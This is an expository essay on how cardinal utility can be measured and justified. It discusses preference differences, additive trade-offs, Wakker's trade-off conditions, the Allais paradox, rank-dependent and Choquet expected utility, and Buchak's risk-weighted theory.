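Concatenation is the most important of these axioms, and in 1938 Samuelson called it an arbitrary restriction on preferences. Baccelli disagrees, because an ordinary ranking of options already determines some comparisons between differences, and those comparisons satisfy concatenation, reversal and the other standard axioms. In his view, a cardinal scale adds only completeness.

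But the comparisons that a ranking leaves open must also satisfy concatenation, and they may not. Suppose someone ranks six jobs from first (best) to sixth (worst). They think the step from the second job to the first is greater than the step from the fifth to the fourth, and that the step from the third to the second is greater than the step from the sixth to the fifth. They might still think the step from the third to the first is smaller than the step from the sixth to the fourth. Their ranking doesn't rule this out, so Samuelson's doubt still applies to these comparisons.

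### What choices can reveal

Roy Allen, commenting on Lange in 1935, objected that people cannot express comparisons of preference differences through their choices, and that only introspection could support such comparisons. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, tried to answer this objection by describing choices that would reveal the comparisons.

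In one of their schemes, Jones owns a radio and a bicycle and can pay to replace either with a better one. If he would pay more to upgrade the radio, the utility difference between the two radios is greater than that between the two bicycles. This assumes only that a greater utility difference is worth a higher payment, not that utility is proportional to money. Hours of work could replace money. Baccelli and Mongin point out that both versions assume Jones ranks amounts of money or work in the same way whatever else he owns, which is a form of separability. Both also require his preferences to be continuous, so that some payment exactly matches each upgrade.

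Another scheme compares preference differences without a common currency. An experimenter gives a housewife a toaster and a waxer, then offers to exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she exchanges the toaster, her preference for the waffle iron over the toaster is at least as strong as her preference for the blender over the waxer. A series of such offers could compare every preference difference with every other.

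Suppes and Winet note that her choice can also be described as a preference for owning a waffle iron and a waxer over owning a toaster and a blender. This preference reveals a comparison of differences only if the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its parts, so the appliances must be neither complements nor substitutes. If the housewife had a toaster and a mixer, she might refuse to exchange the toaster for a blender, because a blender may add little when she already has a mixer. She would gladly make the same exchange if she had a toaster and a waxer.

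In practice, people don't exchange something for something worse unless someone forces them to. Baccelli and Mongin reply to this difficulty that experimenters could impose such exchanges, as they impose other artificial choices, or could observe only improvements and infer the rest from the reversal axiom. They conclude that exchanges of this kind can in principle reveal preference differences through choice. In 1965, however, Suppes and Duncan Luce knew of no experiment that had tried this.

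Suppes and Winet did not think utility had to be based on choice alone, and saw no reason for welfare economists to be ashamed of using introspection. But people may not have clear answers to introspective questions. Allais asked people whether their preference for inheriting 400 million over 200 million would be stronger than their preference for inheriting 300 million over 100 million. Bouyssou and Vansnick report that Machina said he would respond by asking what the question meant.

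### Trade-offs between attributes

One can also measure utility differences by what people give up for them. Suppose someone compares jobs by salary, commute and holidays. With holidays fixed, they are indifferent between the two jobs in each row:

| Short commute | Long commute |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 33,000 |
| 33,000 | 37,000 |
| 37,000 | 42,000 |

Each rise in salary makes up for the same change in commute. If the value of a job is a sum of the form

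V1(salary) + V2(commute) + V3(holidays),

the three rises are equal steps in V1, and the rise from 33,000 to 42,000 is worth twice as much as the rise from 30,000 to 33,000. No comparison involves a lottery or a judgement about differences.

The Debreu theorem that turns the sure-thing principle into a sum over events also applies to attributes, if at least three of them matter and each varies over a continuum. The sure-thing principle then becomes *separability*: if two options have the same level of some attribute, changing that shared level doesn't change which option the agent prefers. Preferences are represented by a sum of functions, one for each attribute, which are unique up to multiplying them all by one positive number and adding a constant to each. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 2013, first published in 1960) uses one geometric result about three families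 of parallel lines to derive cardinal utility from lotteries, from choice frequencies and from independent attributes.

With two attributes, separability is too weak. Consider someone who values a breakfast by the number of coffees plus the number of pastries, plus 1 for each coffee that comes with a pastry. More of either is always better, whatever the amount of the other, so separability holds. This person is indifferent between

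- 4 coffees with no pastries and 2 coffees with 1 pastry (both worth 4);
- 2 coffees with 3 pastries and 7 coffees with no pastries (both worth 7).

If the values were sums, we could write the two indifferences as equations and add them. Cancelling the common terms would then make 4 coffees with 3 pastries as good as 7 coffees with 1 pastry, but the first bundle is worth 10 and the second 9. With two attributes, we must therefore assume this pattern of inference separately, as the *Thomsen condition*.

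A third attribute makes separability more demanding. Suppose the same person also values bars of chocolate at 1.5 each. If they have 2 coffees and 3 pastries, another coffee adds 2, so they prefer it to another bar. If they have 2 coffees but only 1 pastry, another coffee adds 1, so they prefer the chocolate. This violates separability, because their preference changes with the number of pastries even though that number is the same in both options.

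The third attribute must also allow fine adjustments. In *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, Gonzales constructs preferences where the third attribute has only two possible levels. Separability holds for all three attributes, but the Thomsen condition fails for the other two, so no sum of utilities for the individual attributes represents the preferences.

Continuity is therefore also a stronger assumption than it looks. Wakker imagines a scientist who observes how someone ranks options with three attributes, each at a low, middle or high level. With the third attribute fixed, the person is indifferent between (low, middle) and (middle, low), and between (high, low) and (low, high), but prefers (high, middle) to (middle, high). Adding the two indifferences as before shows that no sum of attribute utilities fits these preferences. The observations are consistent with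 completeness, transitivity, separability and continuity taken one at a time, but not with all four together, because continuity guarantees intermediate levels to which separability then applies.

### Trade-offs between states

For bets, the attributes are the amounts of money that an agent gets in different states. Separability is then the sure-thing principle, and it gives each state its own utility function. *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility* (Wakker, 1984) gives a condition under which a single function serves for all states.

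Suppose that, in some state that matters to the agent, getting a rather than b is at most just enough to make up for a disadvantage elsewhere, while getting c rather than d is at least enough to make up for the same disadvantage. The trade-off between c and d is then at least as strong as the one between a and b. Wakker's condition, *cardinal coordinate independence*, requires that in every state, if getting a rather than b makes up for some disadvantage elsewhere, getting c rather than d does too.

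For example, consider an agent who makes these four choices, where each bet gives one amount if it rains and another if it is dry:

| Chosen bet (rain, dry) | Rejected bet (rain, dry) |
|---|---|
| (100, 20) | (0, 80) |
| (100, 80) | (200, 20) |
| (0, 200) | (225, 100) |
| (225, 0) | (0, 100) |

In the first choice, getting 100 rather than 0 if it rains outweighs getting 20 rather than 80 if it is dry. In the second, getting 200 rather than 100 if it rains does not outweigh the same disadvantage. So the step from 0 to 100 matters more than the step from 100 to 200 when it rains. The reverse is true when it is dry, because in the last two choices the step from 100 to 200 outweighs getting 0 rather than 225 if it rains, but the step from 0 to 100 does not.

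No expected utility fits these choices. Let p be the probability of rain. The first two choices require

p(U(100) − U(0)) > (1 − p)(U(80) − U(20)) > p(U(200) − U(100)),

so U(100) − U(0) is greater than U(200) − U(100), whatever p is. By the same reasoning, the last two require it to be smaller.

The agent nevertheless satisfies the sure-thing principle. It values an amount x at √x if it rains and at x²/1000 if it is dry, and adds the two values. The chosen bets are worth 10.4, 16.4, 40 and 15, and the rejected ones are worth 6.4, about 14.5, 25 and 10 respectively. This agent has a cardinal utility function for each state, but the two functions order utility differences between amounts differently.

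Wakker proved that, with finitely many states, a continuous weak order over bets satisfies his condition exactly when it has an expected utility representation with some probabilities and a continuous utility function. If at least two states matter, the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. If only one matters, the function is only ordinal, because there is no other state to trade off against. In 1986 he extended the theorem from money to any outcomes that form a connected space, and in 1988 he filled a gap in the proof that the utility function is continuous. Savage needed infinitely many states to obtain exact numbers, whereas Wakker's theorem uses a continuum of outcomes.

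The condition implies the sure-thing principle, by a short argument. Suppose an agent prefers one bet to another, and both give 100 if it rains. Getting 100 rather than 100 is no advantage at all, and neither is getting 200 rather than 200, so the two trade-offs are equally strong. By Wakker's condition, replacing the first with the second cannot reverse the preference. The agent must still like the first bet at least as much when both give 200 if it rains, and this is what the sure-thing principle requires. Someone who rejects the principle must therefore deny that their trade-offs between amounts of money have the same order in every state, at least when all bets count. (Some theories that let people distort probabilities keep the condition for bets that rank the states in the same order.)

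Wakker hoped his condition would help connect the older meaning of cardinal utility, strength of preference, with its meaning in expected utility theory. But he derives the trade-offs from choices between bets, so they also reflect any dislike of risk. A person might regard the steps from 0 to 50 euros and from 50 to 100 as equal improvements, but value 50 euros for certain the same as a 0.6 chance of 100. If this person maximizes expected utility, they satisfy Wakker's condition, yet their choices between bets make the first step the stronger trade-off.

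### Choice frequencies

People don't always choose the same way when they face the same options again. Psychologists and economists have tried to use this inconsistency to measure utility, on the idea that people choose the better option more reliably when it is much better. If p(w, x) is how often someone chooses w over x, the proposal is that

p(w, x) ≥ p(y, z) if and only if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

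In a letter to Luce, Savage objected with the example of a boy choosing among a pony, an ordinary bicycle and a better bicycle. The boy might choose the pony over the ordinary bicycle 52% of the time, the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time, and the better bicycle over the ordinary one every time. The difference between the two bicycles then looks small if it is measured by adding the differences between each bicycle and the pony, but very large if the bicycles are compared directly.

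These three numbers don't contradict the proposal on their own, because it concerns only the order of the differences, but they can when combined with other choices. Suppose the boy chooses two sweets over one 55% of the time, three over two 55% of the time, and three over one 60% of the time. Each extra sweet is then a greater step than either step involving the pony, so two extra sweets should be a greater improvement than replacing the worse bicycle with the better one. But the frequencies imply the opposite, because he chooses three sweets over one only 60% of the time and the better bicycle over the worse one every time. Concatenation fails here because the bicycles are so alike that the boy can easily see which is better, and the frequency reflects this ease of comparison rather than the size of the difference.

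Baccelli and Mongin report that Luce and Suppes could not fully answer Savage. They add that frequencies are an odd measure of strength of preference, since theorists introduced them for people who have no stable ranking of the options or who make mistakes in acting on one. The method cannot measure strength of preference for someone who never makes mistakes. If they always choose a over b, b over c and a over c, the formula makes all three differences equal, which is impossible when the first two are positive and add up to the third.

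### Whether expected utilities measure preference differences

If expected utilities already measured preference differences, these other methods would be unnecessary. The equal-chance argument for this view is that someone who prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x must prefer w to x by more than they prefer y to z. As Luce and Raiffa objected, that step needs an assumption about preference differences, which the axioms for lotteries don't contain.

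Suppes often wrote as if the numbers had this meaning. In 1957 he, Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel tried to measure utilities for small sums of money using a bet whose two outcomes people would consider equally likely. Such a bet was hard to find, because their subjects seemed to prefer betting on one side of a fair coin, or on odd rather than even rolls of a die. They eventually engraved a die with two nonsense syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ. The results did not settle whether people maximize expected utility. Even if they had settled it, Luce and Raiffa's objection would still have applied.

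Allais was sure that people have a scale of preference differences, here called v, and argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's u, if it existed at all, would have to agree with v. Expected utility would then allow people to care only about the average of v and not about its spread, which Allais thought far too restrictive. In defense of expected utility, Savage denied that there was any such v, or any usable way to find it, while Luce, Raiffa and Fishburn accepted that v might exist but saw no reason for u to match it.

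Bouyssou and Vansnick worked out when the two scales match. In general, u measures preference differences exactly when these two claims are equivalent: the agent prefers w to x at least as much as y to z, and an even chance of w or z is at least as good as an even chance of y or x. This turns the equal-chance argument into an explicit assumption. If both scales exist and every lottery is exactly as good as some sure outcome, as is plausible for money, a weaker assumption is enough, namely that y lies midway between x and z in preference whenever y is as good as an even chance of x or z. Their result contradicts a theorem Allais had published, that the scales always match in a similar setting.

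Another assumption, which Allais and David Bell proposed independently, links the scales without making them equal. Suppose that if every outcome of a lottery improves by the same amount on the v scale, the sure outcome that is as good as the lottery improves by that amount too. Allais thought that this made u and v coincide. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that, if both are smooth and increasing, u is either an affine or an exponential function of v. For the person who values 50 euros the same as a 0.6 chance of 100, and for whom every extra euro is an equal improvement, the exponential version gives

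u = 1.8 × (1 − (4/9)^v),

where v is 0 for nothing, 0.5 for 50 euros and 1 for 100. This person values an even chance of 0 or 100 euros at about 40 euros. They would therefore value an even chance of 50 or 150 at about 90.

Most experiments that measured both u and v found large differences between them for the same person, which the subjects attributed to special features of risky choices. One study found that an exponential function often links the two scales. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the measured u also depends on how experimenters ask the questions. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found that u and v differed about as much as two versions of u obtained by different methods.

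The two scales must also agree if society's scale of each kind is a weighted sum of individuals' scales. According to Harsanyi's theorem, the utility function for society's choices among lotteries is a weighted sum of individual expected-utility functions. Charles Harvey proved a similar theorem for scales of preference differences in 1999. In *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, Hosoya (2023) shows that each person's u and v coincide if the assumptions of both theorems hold, people's situations can vary independently, and at least two people are not indifferent to everything.

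To see why, suppose that Ann's expected utility for an amount of money x is √x, while her scale of preference differences is x itself. Suppose also that some gain for Bob adds 1 to the sum of expected utilities. Society is then indifferent between that gain and raising Ann from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9. On Ann's scale of preference differences, these rises are 1, 3 and 5. If the sum of such scales also represents society's ranking, all three must equal Bob's gain on his scale, which is impossible. Additive representations of the same ranking are nearly unique, so they cannot differ in this way.

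Hosoya treats the result as a reason to doubt Harsanyi's axiom that society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. For lotteries that affect only Ann, the axiom makes society adopt her attitude to risk, but Hosoya thinks people should be more careful when acting for society than when acting for themselves.

### Where separability returns

In another paper, Wakker (1988), in *Derived Strengths of Preference Relations on Coordinates*, puts several of these conditions in a common form. An attribute reveals that one trade-off is stronger than another when the first makes up for some disadvantage in the other attributes and the second does not. For continuous weak orders, each condition then forbids a particular kind of contradiction:

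| Condition | Forbidden contradiction | Resulting representation |
|---|---|---|
| Separability, or the sure-thing principle | having x rather than x is stronger than having y rather than y | a sum of functions, if at least three attributes matter |
| Triple cancellation | one attribute reveals opposite orders of two trade-offs | a sum of functions, if at least two attributes matter |
| Cardinal coordinate independence | any attributes, the same or different, reveal opposite orders of two trade-offs | a weighted sum of one function u |

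Direct comparisons of differences also involve separability, because u(w) − u(x) is the sum of u(w) and −u(x). If the step from b to a is greater than the step from b to c, then the step to a must be greater than the step to c from any other starting point too. Choice frequencies must satisfy the same condition. An agent with any of these kinds of cardinal utility must ignore whatever two options, or two changes, have in common when comparing them.

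Still, different methods require the agent to ignore different things, and someone can accept separability in one setting and reject it in another. A person may maximize expected utility over lotteries whose prizes are shoes, and so satisfy independence, although the value of a left shoe depends on having the right one. This person has no additive utility over left and right shoes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that the outcomes of a lottery are mutually exclusive does not support separability here, because people own both shoes at once.

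Preference differences can also yield a cardinal utility when independence fails. The agent who gives a chance p of the better outcome a weight of p² violates independence, and calibrating its utilities with different reference outcomes produced conflicting scales. But suppose the utilities 0, 0.25, 0.64 and 1 in that example also measure the agent's preference differences, and the outcomes belong to a continuum such as amounts of money. Midpoint questions would then yield these utilities without any gambles. The agent is indifferent between the outcome with utility 0.25 and an even chance of the best or worst outcome, so an observer who knows the utilities could infer that it gives a probability of 1/2 a weight of only 1/4.

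## Rank-dependent theories that keep cardinal utility

We can measure the utility function of the agent who squares probabilities from gambles alone, without asking about midpoints. This agent follows *rank-dependent utility*, a theory the economist John Quiggin introduced in the early 1980s. The theory drops full independence but determines u as precisely as expected utility does. It also allows the pattern of choices that Allais published in 1953, the best-known violation of independence.

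### The Allais choices

Someone chooses first between P and Q, and then between P′ and Q′:

| | Chance of nothing | Chance of 1 million | Chance of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| P′ | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Q′ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Buchak writes in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that most people prefer P to Q but Q′ to P′. P guarantees a million, and many people would not risk losing that for a modest chance of five million. P′ and Q′ will both probably pay nothing, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so people choose Q′ for its larger prize.

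P′ and Q′ are what remains of P and Q when nothing replaces a 0.89 chance of a million in each. Independence therefore rules the pattern out, and no utilities for the three outcomes can reproduce it. Preferring P to Q requires

u(1m) > 0.89·u(1m) + 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0), so 0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring Q′ to P′ requires

0.10·u(5m) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m) + 0.89·u(0), so 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m).

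These contradict each other. Some defenders of expected utility reply that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from simply getting nothing. Rank-dependent utility leaves the outcomes as they are and changes the rule for combining them.

### Weighting by rank

To value a lottery, start with the utility of its worst outcome. Then add each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that far. If the outcomes from worst to best are x1, …, xn, with probabilities p1, …, pn, the value is

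u(x1) + w(p2 + … + pn)·(u(x2) − u(x1)) + … + w(pn)·(u(xn) − u(xn−1)).

The *weighting function* w never decreases, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the formula is expected utility.

Buchak gives the example of a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2 and $2 or $4 with probability 1/4 each. If utility equals money and w(p) = p², the gamble's value is 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375, while its expected value is 2. The worst outcome gets a weight of 3/4 instead of 1/2, which accounts for most of the difference.

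Earlier theories gave each outcome a weight that depended only on its own probability, and these weights did not have to add up to 1. If we squared each probability separately, an even chance of $100 or $101 would be worth about 50, so the agent would rather have $100 for certain than a gamble that never pays less. Weighting by rank avoids this, because the weights always add up to 1.

In the Allais choices, let the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million be 0, 0.6 and 1, and let w(p) = p² again. Q, for instance, is worth 0.99² × 0.6 + 0.10² × 0.4, or about 0.592.

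| | Value with utilities 0, 0.6, 1 | Value with utilities cubed (0, 0.216, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Q | 0.592 | 0.220 |
| P′ | 0.0073 | 0.0026 |
| Q′ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the original utilities, the agent prefers P to Q and Q′ to P′, as most people do. Cubing the utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the agent then prefers Q to P. So the spacing of the utilities matters, as it does in expected utility. With this w, the Allais pattern appears only if the utility of a million is between about 0.33 and 0.83.

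More generally, some u reproduces the pattern if w(0.10) is positive and

w(0.11) − w(0.10) < 1 − w(0.99).

A percentage point must count for more when it raises a probability from 99% to 100% than when it raises it from 10% to 11%. If w(p) = p², for example, w rises by 0.0199 in the first case and 0.0021 in the second. Buchak writes that the pattern requires w to be convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, but the inequality she derives also holds for some functions that aren't convex. One is w(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p for every p strictly between 0 and 1, which isn't convex because it jumps just above 0.

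### Options that rank the states alike

Suppose the prizes depend on drawing one of 100 balls, of which 89 are white, 10 red and 1 blue. All four lotteries pay according to colour:

| | White | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1m | 1m | 1m |
| Q | 1m | 5m | 0 |
| P′ | 0 | 1m | 1m |
| Q′ | 0 | 5m | 0 |

The Allais pattern violates the sure-thing principle here too, but changing the white column also changes how the colours rank. White is better than blue in Q and worse than blue in P′.

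Two options are *comonotonic* if, whenever one gives a strictly better outcome in one state than in another, the other option gives at least as good an outcome in the first state as in the second. Among comonotonic options, each state keeps the same weight, so rank-dependent utility equals expected utility with these weights as the probabilities, and shared outcomes cancel. A rank-dependent agent therefore satisfies the *comonotonic sure-thing principle*, which says that changing a shared outcome does not affect preferences if the options before and after the change are all comonotonic with one another.

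Wakker shows that this restriction separates the two theories. In every version of rank-dependent utility that had an axiomatic derivation by 1996, an agent who satisfies the unrestricted sure-thing principle maximizes expected utility. He and his colleagues also tested the restriction in an experiment with known probabilities. The results suggested that rank-dependent utility, without further assumptions about w, describes choices no better than expected utility does. The theory shows that an agent who violates independence can have a cardinal utility, but this is weak evidence that people are such agents.

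### Measuring utility without knowing the weights

Calibration failed for the agent who squares probabilities because the scores mixed up u and w. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, avoid this with the *trade-off method*. Choose a probability p, two reference amounts r and R, with R the larger, and a starting amount x0 that is at least R. Then ask for the amount x1 that makes these gambles equally good:

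- x1 with probability p, and r otherwise;
- x0 with probability p, and R otherwise.

Next, put x1 in place of x0 and ask for the amount x2 that restores indifference, and so on.

In each gamble, the outcome with probability p is at least as good as the other one, so its weight is w(p). The indifference means that

w(p)·u(x1) + (1 − w(p))·u(r) = w(p)·u(x0) + (1 − w(p))·u(R),

which rearranges to

u(x1) − u(x0) = (u(R) − u(r)) × (1 − w(p))/w(p).

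The right-hand side does not contain x0 or x1, so it is the same for the step from x1 to x2 and for every later step. The amounts are therefore equally spaced in utility. We do not need to know w(p), as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1 and stays the same throughout.

Suppose two agents have the utility function √x, but one squares probabilities and the other maximizes expected utility. With p = 1/2, r = 0 and R = 1, starting from 1 euro, they answer as follows:

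| | x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares probabilities | 1 | 16 | 49 | 100 |
| Their utilities | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Maximizes expected utility | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Their utilities | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The agents give different amounts, but both sequences are equally spaced in √x, so both lead to the same utility function. Moving r and R closer together gives a finer sequence. Once we know u, we can find w by calibration, as we can when the utilities come from midpoint questions.

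The method does not require a numerical probability. It can use an event such as "the surgery succeeds", or the word "probably", as long as the person gives it the same weight in each question. But if R were above x0, the event would change rank partway through the questions, and its weight could change.

In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, people imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which. The usual operation would give them 5 more years of life with the first disease and 6 with the second. A new operation would give 2 years with the first, and they said how many years it would have to give with the second for the two operations to be equally good. Each person's answer then replaced the 6 years in the next question. The average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

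Twenty people also answered calibration questions about their own sequence, with its first and last values as the reference outcomes. The second column gives the average chance of the last value that they considered as good as each intermediate value for certain:

| Intermediate value | Average answer, years of life | Prediction if w(p) = p | Prediction if w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
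| x2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| x3 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The answers are far from the predictions of expected utility and close to those for squared probabilities. But in a similar experiment with money, the averages were only 0.36, 0.56 and 0.79. Under rank-dependent utility, w doesn't depend on what is at stake, so a typical w should fit both experiments. Different people took part in each, which may explain some of the gap. Wakker and Deneffe also suspect that people focus too much on probabilities when they have to answer with a probability. The experiments are therefore better evidence against expected utility than for rank-dependent utility.

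### When the utility function is unique

Rank-dependent utility requires more than the comonotonic sure-thing principle, just as expected utility requires more than the full principle, which yields only a sum with a separate function for each state. Trade-offs must also have the same order wherever one measures them. Köbberling and Wakker (2003), in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, call their version of this condition *comonotonic trade-off consistency*. If getting a rather than b offsets exactly the same disadvantage as getting c rather than d, then no other measurement may show that getting an outcome better than a, rather than b, offsets the same disadvantage as getting c rather than d. The condition applies only when the four options in each measurement are comonotonic. Without that limit, it would lead to full expected utility, as Wakker's original trade-off condition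 does.

Trade-off measurements must agree across different rankings of the states, as well as within each ranking. Otherwise, the agent could have a different u for each ranking.

Köbberling and Wakker assume *solvability*: if one outcome of an option would make it too good to match another option, and a different outcome would make it too bad, some intermediate outcome makes the match exact. Given this, preferences have a rank-dependent representation exactly when they satisfy four conditions:

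- they are a weak order;
- an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall;
- equally spaced sequences of outcomes, like those from the trade-off method, cannot go on forever between two fixed outcomes;
- comonotonic trade-off consistency holds.

The weights are then unique, and u is unique up to positive affine transformation, so we cannot redescribe an expected-utility maximizer as someone with a different u and a curved w. As with expected utility, the cardinality is relative to the form of the representation.

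Utility is only ordinal, however, for an agent who judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome, so that w(p) is 0 for every p below 1. This agent never trades one possible outcome off against another, so any increasing transformation of u, such as u³, represents the same preferences.

Solvability requires a rich set of outcomes, such as amounts of money, although some finite sets with equal spacing also satisfy it. A few derivations use a rich set of probabilities instead. With only the three Allais outcomes, let m be the utility of a million, with nothing at 0 and 5 million at 1. If a is the chance of at least a million and b the chance of 5 million, the value of a lottery is

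m·w(a) + (1 − m)·w(b).

This is a sum of a function of a and a function of b. If w is continuous and increasing, the usual uniqueness result for such sums fixes the relative sizes of the two functions. These relative sizes determine m, even though there are only three outcomes.

### Unknown probabilities

David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa extended the idea to events without known probabilities. In *Choquet expected utility*, a weight W(E) for each event replaces w(p). An event that includes another has at least as much weight, but the weights of two separate events need not sum to the weight of their union. For example, an agent might give rain and dry weather a weight of 0.4 each. If winning a prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, a bet on either has utility 0.4.

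Suppose we mix each of these bets half and half with the bet on dry weather. Mixing the bet on dry weather with itself changes nothing, so it is still worth 0.4. Mixing the bet on rain with it gives a 1/2 chance of the prize whatever the weather, which is worth 0.5. The bet on dry weather *hedges* the bet on rain by paying when the other does not. The agent was indifferent between the original bets but prefers the second mixture to the first, which violates independence.

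Schmeidler's *comonotonic independence* excludes such cases. It applies only when the act that is mixed in ranks the states in the same way as the two acts it joins, so that it cannot hedge either of them. By contrast, Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023) prove in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* that requiring independence only for acts that rank the states in *opposite* ways is enough for full expected utility.

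The core of their proof is short. Write acts as lists of utilities, and let I be a function that gives their values and is additive for acts that rank the states in opposite ways. For any act X, the acts X and −X do so, so I(−X) = −I(X). If X and Y rank the states alike, then X + Y and −Y rank them in opposite ways, and therefore

I(X) = I(X + Y) + I(−Y) = I(X + Y) − I(Y).

The functional I is therefore also additive for acts that rank the states alike. With finitely many states in a fixed order, any act is the sum of one that never falls along the order and one that never rises, so I is additive for all acts. A defender of independence therefore has to defend it only for the strongest hedges, which Schmeidler's axiom does not cover.

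In *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent values an act at its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. If the probability of rain could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on rain and a bet on dry weather are again worth 0.4 each. Whenever the better outcome comes with rain, the agent uses the lowest probability of rain, so rain has a constant weight of 0.4. The trade-off method therefore works here too, if every gamble has two outcomes and puts the better one on the same event.

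Ghirardato and Marinacci (2000), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Separation of Utility and Beliefs*, build a general class of preferences on this observation. If an act gives x in event A and y otherwise, and x is at least as good as y, its value must be

ρ(A)·u(x) + (1 − ρ(A))·u(y),

where ρ(A) is the agent's *willingness to bet* on A. For acts with more than two outcomes, they require only that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The class includes Choquet and maxmin expected utility, versions that average the lowest and highest expected utilities, and Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion. Ghirardato and Marinacci argue that no weaker model separates a cardinal utility from a unique measure of beliefs.

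Cumulative prospect theory lies outside the class because its event weights can differ between gains and losses, but its u is still cardinal. Köbberling and Wakker show that, once the reference point between gains and losses is assigned utility 0, u is unique up to multiplication by a positive number.

These theorems differ in how much independence they keep:

| Theorem | What remains of independence | Domain |
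|---|---|---|
| Schmeidler, for Choquet expected utility | full independence for lotteries; for acts, only if the act mixed in ranks the states like the others | acts that lead to a lottery in each state |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, for maxmin expected utility | full independence for lotteries; for acts, only when mixing in the same lottery in every state | the same |
| Köbberling and Wakker, for Choquet expected utility | consistent trade-offs among acts that rank the states alike | finitely many states, with an extension to infinitely many; outcomes that satisfy solvability |
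| Ghirardato and Marinacci, for their general class | independence for certain mixtures of two-outcome acts that depend on the same event and rank the states alike | a continuum of outcomes, such as money, and an event with a weight strictly between 0 and 1 |

In the theorems of Schmeidler and of Gilboa and Schmeidler, agents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries, which make u cardinal. These theorems are therefore not counterexamples to the claim that cardinal utility needs independence. The other two theorems are counterexamples, because they need no lotteries. Ghirardato and Marinacci construct mixtures from the agent's preferences by replacing two outcomes in each state with a sure outcome that is as good as a bet between them.

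Their theorem also depends on a rich domain. With finitely many states and outcomes, the same preferences can have two representations of the required form whose utilities are not affine transformations of each other. This can happen even when both representations are expected utilities, so the problem is not specific to theories without independence.

### Buchak's theory of rational choice

Economists usually offer rank-dependent utility as a description of how people choose. Buchak defends a version of it, *risk-weighted expected utility*, as a theory of how they may rationally choose. It uses the rank-dependent formula, but the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, as in Savage's theory. Buchak interprets the weighting function, r, as the agent's attitude to risk.

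She compares two people who prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences with a utility function that flattens out as money increases. Risk-weighted expected utility can instead give Bob a linear utility function and a convex r. The trade-off method would distinguish the two people, because Bob's answers would be equally spaced in dollars.

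For small stakes, the expected-utility explanation has implausible consequences. Buchak cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin about people who, however rich they are, turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If such a person maximizes expected utility with a utility function that never gets steeper, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Someone with a linear utility function and r(1/2) = 0.45 would also turn down the small bet, since 0.45 × 110 is less than 0.55 × 100, but they would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,250.

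Buchak locates the dispute with expected utility in the trade-off axiom. Consider an agent who compares these bets on a coin:

| Bet 1 (heads, tails) | Bet 2 (heads, tails) | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| ($10, $150) | ($0, $170) | indifferent |
| ($110, $150) | ($100, $170) | indifferent |
| ($10, $50) | ($0, $70) | indifferent |
| ($110, $50) | ($100, $70) | prefers bet 2 |

In the first two rows, an extra $10 on heads makes up for $20 less on tails, whether it raises the prize from $0 or from $100. The unrestricted axiom requires these two increases to count equally in every other trade-off, so the agent should also be indifferent in the last row. But heads is the worse result in the first three rows and the better one in the last. An agent with a linear utility function and r(1/2) = 1/3 has these preferences, because the worse result gets a weight of 2/3.

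Pessimism could also explain the same choices, if the agent thinks heads more likely whenever it would bring the worse prize. Buchak rules this out with an axiom from Mark Machina and Schmeidler that gives the agent stable probabilities for events. The agent then believes that heads and tails are equally likely but gives more weight to the worse outcome.

Buchak's theorem combines Köbberling and Wakker's axioms with those of Machina and Schmeidler, and its assumptions are stronger than either set alone. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Risk and Rationality* explains that the theorem follows Savage's approach, with separate but linked sets of events, outcomes and acts. From the agent's preferences it derives unique probabilities, a unique risk function r, and a utility function u that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

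This matters for philosophers who think that utility is only a construction from preferences. If they define utility as the quantity whose expectation an agent maximizes, someone with the Allais preferences has no utility function. Buchak's theorem gives them another definition, under which that person has a utility function and differences in utility are meaningful.

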